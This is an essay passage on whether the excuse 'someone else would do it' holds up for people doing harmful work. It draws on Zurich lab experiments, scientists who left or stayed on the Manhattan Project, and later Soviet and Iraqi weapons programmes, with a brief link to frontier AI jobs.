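This excuse is weaker than the replacement argument because the mice died in the same way whoever took the money, so nobody could claim to kill them more carefully than the next person would. Falk and colleagues also quote Boris Johnson, who made a claim of that kind in 2016, when he was a British minister. He argued against suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia because other Western countries would take over the trade with "nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law". Falk and colleagues acknowledge that this is a refined version of the excuse, but suspect that such claims are often still excuses. They quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, but that this did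 not excuse him.

Whether people use the excuse that somebody else would step in may depend on how widely others condemn the act. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported a clear pattern in which participants did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious, describing the data only as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

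If they are right, the excuse should be least persuasive to someone like George, since most people condemn chemical warfare. It should be more persuasive in frontier AI, where there is no settled norm against training a larger model and many who do it think it is beneficial. More of the careful people would then take jobs building these models, and sorting would be weaker than it was in Zurich.

The excuse may have influenced the Zurich students too. Scrupulous students applied for the immoral job 61.6% of the time in 2017, when staying out could reduce the harm, and 79.4% of the time in 2023, when it could not. The two experiments also differed in pay, charities and the alternative work on offer, so the rise may have had other causes.

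### From students to scientists

Both experiments tested people for dishonesty and then offered them a job that involved lying, which few weapons scientists are paid to do. Unsurprisingly, the liars minded the job less. The survey gives some evidence about ordinary jobs. Several days before the 2017 experiment, 237 of the students rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known organisations, ranging from the Red Cross to Marlboro. They did this before the survey mentioned morality.

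Even the less scrupulous students were less willing to work in industries that other people considered immoral. On a scale from 0 to 1, their willingness was about 0.23 lower for an industry rated very immoral than for a neutral one, compared with about 0.31 lower among the scrupulous students. For individual organisations, the drops were 0.14 and 0.29 respectively. Scruples were therefore related to where students said they would work, but for industries the gap between the groups was smaller than the drop common to both. The students were stating intentions and had not yet had to turn down a salary.

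The die game may not measure a stable trait. The share of students it classed as less scrupulous rose from 27.5% in 2017 to 53.7% in 2023, although both samples came from the same pool and each extra point earned only half as much in 2023. One difference is that lying in 2017 deprived children of malaria treatment, while lying in 2023 moved money between two American campaign groups. If that explains the change, a person's honesty in the game depends on who would be hurt, and a score from one setting may be a poor guide to how the same person would behave when working on a reactor or a language model.

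Honesty is also different from technical care. A careful engineer notices what could go wrong and insists on testing it, which takes knowledge as well as good motives. Participants in Zurich needed no such knowledge, because the less harmful option was labelled and anybody could choose it by picking up a smaller Lego brick. A scrupulous but mediocre engineer may miss a fault that a cynical but able one would find.

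The jobs also needed no scarce skill, so any student could replace any other. An employer looking for one of the few people who can design a warhead cares mainly about ability and may have to take whoever is available. Schneider and colleagues' model predicts only partial sorting if workers also differ in productivity.

The sums were small. The immoral job paid about a franc a round in the later stages of the 2023 experiment, and the final donations came to 218 francs for the NRA and 264 for Everytown. A scientist with a mortgage and a narrow specialism gives up much more by refusing a job, which should weaken sorting, but the harm at stake may also be far greater, which should strengthen it. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

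The model gives each job a single level of immorality, and the students knew which statement was false and where the money would go, but AI researchers disagree about whether their work is dangerous at all. Someone who takes over a post from a worried colleague may be just as scrupulous but think the risk is low. They would report test results honestly but might not think to test for a danger they did not believe in, and a game about lying would not measure this.

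## What did the Manhattan Project scientists who left or stayed change?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help. Many of its scientists joined because they thought somebody was going to build the bomb and it might be Hitler, a version of the replacement argument. A committee of project scientists in Chicago wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany could make such a weapon "without any moral constraints regarding its use".

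By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Scientists who had joined only to build a bomb before Germany did had lost their reason for continuing. Joseph Rotblat is the only one historians know to have left. Almost everybody else stayed, and some tried to influence how the government used the bomb.

### Rotblat's departure

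Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he described agonising for months over whether to work on a bomb. He consulted Ludwik Wertenstein, his old professor in Warsaw, who would not advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland then convinced Rotblat that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he took the idea to Chadwick.

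In early 1944 Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The agreement between the British and American governments admitted only British subjects, and Rotblat, who meant to go home to Poland, had refused British citizenship. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, made an exception for him. Groves presumably would not have done this if he had thought the next candidate would do just as well.

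Rotblat first publicly explained why he left the Manhattan Project in his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the essay, he recalled Groves saying over dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that Groves was talking about betraying an ally.

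Groves's wording changes from one telling to the next. In the 1989 interview, subduing the Russians is one purpose of the project. In OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a profile from the US Department of Energy, it is the whole purpose. A correspondent of Rotblat's wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that Groves talked about keeping the Russians in check. The difference matters because Groves was misleading his scientists if he had never cared about Germany, but not if he merely saw some future use for the bomb against a rival. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words.

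Rotblat also sometimes talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about Bohr's fear of a nuclear arms race between East and West, which Rotblat had not thought about before. Meanwhile, the size of the American effort persuaded Rotblat that Germany could not be close to a bomb. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on one, and Rotblat asked to leave.

The news about Germany seems to have influenced Rotblat's decision to leave more than Groves's remark did. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, pointed out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner. He made the point in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), a blog post by the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein. Rotblat also told his correspondent in The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but that he left because of the intelligence about Germany.

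When Chadwick passed on the request, he learned that the security officers at Los Alamos had a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to Rotblat, they believed that he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe, though he had Chadwick's permission and the meetings had nothing to do with the project. The dossier also contained dates and conversations that he could easily disprove. The chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

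Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

Andrew Brown, who wrote a biography of Rotblat, thinks that Rotblat was also pushed out. According to a summary by Wellerstein, who had heard Brown speak but had not yet read the book, French scientists attached to the project wanted to return to liberated Paris, where their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a known Communist. This alarmed Groves and caused a dispute between the two governments, which Chadwick could calm by removing everyone on his team who was not British. Rotblat told readers in 1985 that he had left out personal matters and that they were not unimportant. But he also remembered that Chadwick was unhappy about his request to leave and tried to talk him out of it, so Chadwick does not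 seem to have been looking for an excuse to remove him. Both accounts could be partly true if Rotblat asked to leave on grounds of conscience when his departure was convenient.

### The reasons others gave for staying

Rotblat wondered for decades why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany did not leave when he did. He could not ask them at the time, so he relied on conversations from before his resignation and long afterwards.

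The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test, at Alamogordo, New Mexico. Others were willing to wait longer because they believed the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. They planned to work against its further use once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

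In Rotblat's account, none of the three groups of scientists who stayed did so because a less careful person would otherwise have taken the job. A version of this replacement argument, that Germany might build the bomb first, had helped to bring scientists into the project. Two of the groups did expect to use their influence, but only after it was too late to affect the first bombs.

Rotblat thought that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to leave its use to others. This is the impression of one man who had reason to feel isolated, and it is hard to check. Gest, a scientist who signed a petition at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that before the first test, very many of the project's scientists were concerned about how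 the government might use the bomb. The two men worked at different sites, and people can worry about a weapon's use without having scruples about building it.

### What did his exit change?

Rotblat's job at Los Alamos was to measure the gamma rays that uranium gives off when it splits, using a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and he had to build the apparatus first. No account of his departure names a successor. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed, so the others either finished his work or managed without it. In the harm model, this has much the same effect as a refill rate close to 1, even if nobody filled his post.

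Other scientists had refused to join. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who helped explain nuclear fission, declined to go to Los Alamos with the British team, and the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti turned down an invitation to work on the Allied project. Neither refusal is known to have delayed the bomb. The project could do without any one physicist because it had the resources of the American government.

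If more scientists had left at the end of 1944, they might have had more effect. Los Alamos was still struggling with implosion, which meant using explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. If the explosion was not symmetrical, the bomb would fail. Few people understood the problem, so losing several of them could have delayed the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima would have been less vulnerable to resignations, because its design was simpler and its makers did not think they needed to test it. Whether a delay would have saved lives depends on how the war would then have ended, which historians still dispute.

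If Rotblat had stayed, he could hardly have made the bomb less harmful by working carefully, because careful gamma-ray measurements make a better bomb. He would have had to speak up instead. He was better placed to do so than most scientists his age, because he attended the coordinating council, where the heads of sections met. But he recalled that when twenty or so people gathered in the evenings to discuss politics, they talked about things like the division of Germany and tended to avoid the bomb.

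The cover story also prevented his example from influencing anybody. His colleagues gave him a farewell party and had no reason to think that he objected to their work. Williams's precedent effect requires other people to know what somebody did and why, and they did not learn Rotblat's reasons until four decades later. This secrecy is also a reason for some caution about the usual claim that he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Security officers could have silenced others who never wrote about it afterwards.

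### The Franck Report

The most organised objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, which had worked on producing plutonium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), some of its scientists began to consider the bomb's implications after finishing their work for the project. Los Alamos was still under time pressure, which may partly explain why its scientists' objections were less organised. If so, objections came more readily from people who had less left to build and therefore less power to delay the project.

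Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, reported this to his staff the next day. A committee of seven under James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize for physics, then wrote a reply in just over a week.

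Franck and colleagues began with the arms race, arguing that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years because other countries' scientists already understood the basic physics. They thought a monopoly on uranium was unlikely, since the Soviet Union surely had some. Having more bombs than an enemy would not make the country safe either, because a country that expected to lose a long contest would be tempted to strike first. They concluded that only an international agreement could protect American cities, and that an agreement required trust. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, since few countries would then believe that the United States wanted to abolish the weapon.

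The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Under this proposal, the government could use the bomb against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The report also argues that even if international control was hopeless and an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want the race to start as late as possible. The country would need another five or six years to build up a large stock of bombs, and rivals who were unsure whether the weapon worked would be slower to begin. This argument does not depend on pity for the Japanese or trust in the Soviets, and the committee presumably hoped it would appeal to soldiers.

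The committee's forecasts were fairly good. It thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering letter that raised doubts about its recommendations but urged him to study it. The Interim Committee then received the opinion of its own Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, acknowledged that their colleagues were divided. They concluded that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in solving political, social and military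 problems.

Franck's committee itself doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, because ordinary bombing had already burnt most of its big cities. If that doubt was right, an explosion on an empty island was even less likely to break it. But the committee wanted a demonstration chiefly to win an agreement after the war, and the panel rejected it as a way to end the war. The panel mentioned the worry about future negotiations in one sentence and replied that other scientists expected military use to improve international prospects, but it didn't explain how.

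The panel's members had also stayed on the project. They had better access to the government than anyone in Franck's group, and they used it to support the bombing. Thoughtful scientists who stay on a project will not necessarily agree with each other, and those with the most access may have it partly because they see things much as their superiors do.

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified papers, documents that the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice on 21 June. The scientists did get part of what they wanted. Many of them, whether or not they supported a demonstration, thought the United States should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. The panel had wanted to inform the Soviet Union, France and China and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The committee recommended that President Truman inform Stalin at the upcoming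 Potsdam conference. According to OSTI's summary, this meant mentioning that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, which was much less than asking for advice on how to control it.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had sat on Franck's committee, had been trying to reach the president since the spring. He had drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the United States to work on the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State and refused to show it to Truman.

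Szilard then wrote a petition. The 3 July version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Met Lab signed it. Szilard rewrote it to win wider support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms for Japan in detail and Japan had refused to surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Szilard and 69 others signed. Eleven of the signers had "junior" in their job titles and nine were research assistants, but the physicist Eugene Wigner also signed. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed this version.

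Szilard also sent copies of the petition to the other sites. It spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. The physicist Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos but first asked Oppenheimer. Teller later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle in it. He said this long after the two men had fallen out, so he had a motive to blame Oppenheimer. But the argument closely resembles one in the Scientific Panel report that Oppenheimer had signed a few weeks before they spoke.

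Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson and Truman were still in Europe or on their way home. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The secrecy rules had already limited how many people could sign, because many of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb.

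Meanwhile, Truman did part of what the petition asked without having read it. At Potsdam he joined in a public demand for Japan's surrender, which Japan's leaders did not accept. The demand did not mention the atomic bomb, and it did not say what would happen to the emperor, which several of Truman's advisers thought the Japanese most needed to know.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the Met Lab thought. In July 1945 Farrington Daniels, a chemist there, asked eight section chiefs to show members of their groups five options. Each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

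| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring Japan's surrender fastest at the lowest cost in Allied lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
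| Withhold military use but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

According to *Unexpected Opposition*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, somebody manipulated the figures to suggest that 87% of the scientists favoured some sort of military use. That is the correct total for the first three options, which all allow full use in the end. But an official could just as truthfully have reported that 85%, the total for the last four options, wanted the government to try something else before using the bomb to greatest military effect.

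The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean exploding a bomb over a remote naval base or over a city. Someone who had in mind an attack like the one on Hiroshima, followed by a pause, could have voted for it, as could someone who would have been horrified by such an attack.

The poll gives some support to Rotblat's low opinion of his colleagues, though less than he might have expected. Only 19 of the 150, or 13%, ruled out military use in the war against Japan. But 72% chose a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender, which suggests they were not content to leave the matter to others. Daniels did not ask whether the work should have stopped when Germany was defeated, so the poll doesn't show how many agreed with Rotblat's reason for leaving.

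### The people who could change the plan

In the five-person team described earlier, three objectors were enough to stop a launch. In July 1945, 70 signatures and 127 votes for something other than immediate full use did not stop the bombing, because the decision did not depend on how many scientists objected. Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision at all. Barton Bernstein, one of the historians Burr summarizes, thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans, while Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he did choose.

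Objectors who far outranked a junior chemist also failed. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, proposed on 27 June that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard proposed this to Truman in person, but Bard later denied that they had met, and the White House appointment logs support him.

Stimson persuaded Truman to remove Kyoto from the list of targets, against the wishes of Groves, who still considered this interference in the 1960s. Groves said that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed. The decision spared Kyoto, but the bomb was dropped on another city instead. This is a clear case of someone using his position to change what a dangerous project did, and Stimson had that discretion because he was the Secretary of War.

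In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman also misunderstood what he had approved. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Most scholars do not take this at face value, but Wellerstein thinks Truman honestly and mistakenly believed it. Groves was getting the next bomb ready when Truman told his cabinet on 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

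If Wellerstein is right, Truman might have acted differently in July had someone told him what the bomb would do to a city, so the failure to reach him mattered more than it would have if his mind had been made up. Szilard's petition still might not have worked if Groves had passed it on, because it discussed surrender terms and the dangers of a future arms race and did not describe a target. The Franck Report came closer to describing the bomb's effects, since it called the weapon indiscriminate, but it went to Stimson, who already understood this.

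### Influence after the war

The scientists had more success once the bomb was no longer secret. In the autumn of 1945, those from the project's sites formed associations and lobbied Congress against a bill that they feared would leave the military in control of atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Others also wanted this, so the scientists can't take all the credit, but they were now able to argue in public with legislators who had to vote, whereas in July 1945 they could reach the president only through Groves.

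The scientists' wider aim was international control of nuclear weapons, which they did not achieve. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed the Franck Report in May 1946 and now describes it as the seminal document on nuclear arms control, though as its publisher the Bulletin is not a neutral judge. The published text was incomplete because Army censors had inked out sentences in every copy. They had also changed the committee's statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket, replacing "million" with "thousand". Civilian control of the programme also reduced secrecy less than its supporters had hoped. Wellerstein describes how the new commission's leaders tried several times between 1947 and 1950 to fundamentally reform the secrecy rules, and failed.

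### Did it take an insider?

People who defend staying in a dangerous project sometimes say that only insiders have the standing to influence it. This was literally true in wartime, because nobody else knew the Manhattan Project existed. The Franck Report described the committee's members as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger of which the rest of mankind was unaware. If everyone with doubts had refused to join the project, nobody could have written the report.

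But the secrecy that gave insiders their special knowledge also prevented them from sharing it with anyone outside. They could object only to their superiors, who decided how far up to pass each objection. Outsiders didn't have the information, so neither group could affect the decision by persuading the public.

After August 1945, scientists' standing depended on having worked on the bomb, but less clearly on having stayed until the end. Rotblat, who had left eight months earlier, still helped to found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and to organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the uses and dangers of nuclear energy. His later campaigning won him the Nobel Peace Prize. Szilard, who stayed and fought hardest, had little influence on American nuclear policy afterwards, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The comparison proves little,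 because these were two unusual men in different countries, but it suggests that someone who leaves partway through keeps much of the authority that comes from having been there. Meitner and Rasetti, who never joined, could not have described the project from the inside, though Meitner's part in the discovery of fission gave her standing of her own.

Scientists who stayed and objected also took a risk. On 4 July 1945, while the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, seeking evidence to use against Szilard. Two later lists in the project's files sort the signers of the final petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details alongside Szilard's text, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. The lists do not record why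 each person left, and many scientists returned to universities in those years anyway.

In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the head of the new commission, that he had cleared some people for the project despite doubts about their loyalty because he needed their knowledge. He saw no reason why the commission could not remove them now that the need had passed. Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept these people on well after the bombings and so could not have thought them very dangerous. Wellerstein guesses that Szilard was one of them, and thinks Rotblat would have been too if he had still been there.

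Groves had tolerated awkward scientists as long as they were hard to replace. Few of the petition's signers kept working on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others still objected to the work. Franck, who was upset by the bombings, switched to studying photosynthesis.

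## Who took over when scientists refused weapons work after 1945?

Nobody knows who, if anyone, took over Rotblat's measurements at Los Alamos, so his departure is a poor test of whether successors are less careful. Some later cases are better tests because the posts were senior enough for historians to know who came next. They come from the Soviet Union and Iraq, where refusing could lead to prison or worse, and from the United States, where it mostly meant losing money or status. For each, the useful facts are which post fell vacant, who filled it and how soon, whether that person was less careful, and whether the work changed.

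### Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

The Russian physicist Pyotr Kapitsa spent thirteen years in Britain, mostly at Cambridge, until Soviet officials stopped him from going back after a visit home in 1934. The government built him an Institute of Physical Problems in Moscow. By 1945 he also ran a state department that produced oxygen for industry using machines he had invented. That August the government set up a Special Committee, headed by Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the secret police, to speed up work on an atomic bomb. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members.

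Kapitsa soon fell out with Beria. In two letters to Stalin that autumn, he complained that Beria did not respect scientists and was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He asked Stalin to release him from the committee, and Stalin did so in December 1945. Rumours about the second letter spread among physicists, and some later accounts describe Kapitsa as a man who refused to build the bomb and was punished for it.

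Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, gives a less heroic interpretation. In the passages he quotes, Kapitsa proposes finding quicker and cheaper ways to make the bomb and complains that he feels responsible for the project but has "no power to do things my way", but does not object to the bomb itself. Kozhevnikov thinks the threats to resign may have been rhetoric, and that Kapitsa was really telling Stalin he could do a better job with more control.

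Kozhevnikov names nobody who took Kapitsa's seat on the committee, and the project continued in the way Kapitsa had opposed. Kapitsa wanted everyone to concentrate on one approach under a single leader, while Kurchatov pursued several ways of making the explosive material at once. The project's managers also gave two groups of scientists similar tasks and compared the results, which Kapitsa apparently thought wasteful. Beria may have encouraged this duplication to keep the scientists dependent on him. It would also have made each scientist easier to replace, because someone else was already doing much the same work.

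Eight months later, in August 1946, the government removed Kapitsa from both his institute and the oxygen department, officially because of his oxygen machines. A state commission had at first found only slight defects in the latest one. The government then added three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as opponents, and within a month the commission reported that captured German machines were much more economical. His son told PBS that the cause was trouble with Beria. Kozhevnikov has only circumstantial evidence that Beria was behind the removal, but thinks it likely.

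In the same reshuffle, the government gave the oxygen department to M. K. Sukov, a rival who had accused Kapitsa of behaving like a monopolist, and the institute to Anatoly Aleksandrov, who, like Kapitsa, had studied under the physicist Abram Ioffe. There is little evidence about whether Aleksandrov was less careful than Kapitsa, and the comparison would not help the replacement argument much. If Kozhevnikov is right, Kapitsa was an ambitious man who lost a struggle for control of the project, not a scrupulous one who left because he thought it immoral. Kapitsa returned as director in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

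Kozhevnikov applies something like the replacement argument to Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1945 to 1951. Vavilov publicly praised official policy whatever it was and carried out harsh measures against geneticists, but he also tried to limit the damage. In September 1946 he presented the report that led the Academy to fire Kapitsa from the institute, and a year later he privately asked another director to give Kapitsa a job. Kozhevnikov thinks that a more naive or more principled person in Vavilov's place might have been more dangerous to Soviet science. Under Stalin, a successor with more scruples might have provoked worse measures, although the replacement argument usually assumes that a worse successor would have fewer.

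### Landau's withdrawal

The theoretical physicist Lev Landau ran the theory division at Kapitsa's institute. Kapitsa had saved Landau's life by defending him during Stalin's purges. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of archive documents, credits Landau with an important contribution to the theory of nuclear reactors and to the calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs.

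Landau stopped his weapons work after Stalin died in March 1953. His pupil Isaak Khalatnikov later recalled Landau saying that with Stalin gone he was no longer afraid and would not do it any more. Khalatnikov, who already belonged to the group doing the calculations, took over from him.

Landau seems to have suffered little for withdrawing. A secret police report of December 1957, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), still lists him as head of the theory division, although the police were collecting his private remarks, including anti-Soviet comments going back to 1947. He may have been treated better than Kapitsa was seven years earlier because Stalin had died, and perhaps also because Landau had not tried to take any authority away from Beria.

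A successor who trained under the person leaving can start at once and is likely to work in a similar way. In the harm model, r is then close to 1 and the two levels of care are about the same, so leaving has little effect on the harm. Nobody has shown that Khalatnikov was less scrupulous than Landau. Scruples would not have changed much, because the job, like Rotblat's at Los Alamos, was to calculate accurately. Landau had taken part out of fear, so he had no record of restraint for a successor to abandon.

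### Al-Shahristani and Jafar

Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, was the chief scientific adviser to Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission. In an interview with Fisk (1997), in *Iraq's chamber of horrors*, he said that Saddam Hussein came to the commission's offices in 1979 and ordered the scientists to start work on nuclear weapons. By his account, he objected that this would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to acquire them, and Saddam replied that al-Shahristani was a scientist and did not understand politics.

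Security officers arrested him on 4 December 1979, during a board meeting. He told Fisk that he had thought he was crucial to the programme and that they would not dare. They tortured him for 22 days.

It is less clear that Iraqi authorities arrested al-Shahristani for refusing to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's short biography, *Hussain Al-Shahristani*, gives that as the reason for his imprisonment. But he told Fisk that he had been complaining to colleagues about the persecution of Shia Muslims, and that his interrogators wanted him to confess to subversive religious activities. The Philippine Star (2003) reported that the police suspected him of helping to sabotage nuclear materials Iraq was buying from France. The government could have held all three against him.

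Al-Shahristani's refusal during his imprisonment is better established. After he had spent months in custody, the authorities moved him to a palace with good food and films, where Saddam's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti asked him to return to nuclear research. Barzan said Iraq needed an atomic bomb to reshape the Middle East. Al-Shahristani refused and went back to Abu Ghraib prison. The Philippine Star dates the offer to September 1980. He escaped in 1991, during the Allied bombing of Baghdad.

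Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, was one of al-Shahristani's senior colleagues. He wrote to Saddam twice in December 1979 asking for al-Shahristani's release, and in January 1980 intelligence officers detained him too. After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of a secret weapons programme. Under Jafar, the programme worked mainly on enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of the type of uranium atom that a bomb needs.

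Accounts differ about how Jafar came to agree. According to Fox News, his memoir describes 18 months in jail, after which Saddam simply told him to build a bomb. Another Fox News report cites scientists who had defected from Iraq, who said his captors tortured him until he agreed to lead the programme. He had in fact spent much of his detention in a guarded house with a garden, books and a telephone. The dates are uncertain too. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, says Saddam brought him back in September 1981. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, Richard Wilson, a physicist who visited the bombed reactor, puts his release in early July, which fits Jafar's 18 months better.

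Prison may not have turned Jafar from an opponent into a bomb-maker. His two letters protested against the arrest of a colleague, and he may already have been interested in enriching uranium. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that in 1979 Jafar sent an engineer to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, to ask how an unusually large magnet worked. The scientist who met him thought little of the visit, because everything he told the engineer was in published papers. But Gsponer, then a physicist at CERN, concluded that Iraq wanted to use such magnets to separate uranium atoms. Pictures from Iraq after the 1991 war showed that it had used this method, though with a different design of magnet.

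Historians also disagree about whether there was a weapons programme for al-Shahristani to refuse in 1979. Reiter writes that Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb that December, but he relies on Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others have attacked. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes from newer Iraqi sources that the Israeli attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Both could be right if Saddam gave an order in 1979 that led to little organised work.

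Jafar, the successor, was less careful than Al-Shahristani in at least one respect. Al-Shahristani had objected that a bomb would break the treaty. According to Reiter, Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the treaty so that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors, and Saddam agreed. The programme then grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Jafar said that about 8,000 people were involved, directly or indirectly, by the end of 1990, and that Iraq was about three years from a bomb when the Gulf War ended the work.

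This does not mean al-Shahristani should have accepted. He would have had to run the same secret programme for the same dictator, and he could hardly have used the post to insist that Iraq obey the treaty. About a year passed between his refusal and Jafar's appointment, but the programme expanded because of the Israeli attack, so his refusal may not have delayed it.

### What coercion does to the replacement argument

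In the Zurich experiments, scrupulous students could avoid immoral work by giving up a few francs. A dictator can punish refusal far more severely. In the terms of Schneider and colleagues' model, an employer in a free market usually attracts reluctant workers by raising the wage, w. A police state can instead lower u, the value of their alternatives.

In the earlier example, the worker with a θ of 2 refused the more immoral job because it would have left her with 4 and she could get 5 elsewhere. Someone with a θ of 10, who minds immoral work five times as much, would be left with −12 and would never take the job in a free market. But if refusing means prison, which is worth −20 to each of them, both accept. The state can then fill the post with almost anyone, including people with strong moral objections.

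Coercion therefore makes a replacement more likely but gives less reason to expect a careless one. The penalties for refusing are too severe for nearly everybody, so the people who take the jobs are no longer mainly those who mind the work least. If the successor is just as careful as the person who refused, refusing cannot make the harm worse. Fear may well make the successor less careful than he would be in a free country, but the same fear would have affected the person he replaced.

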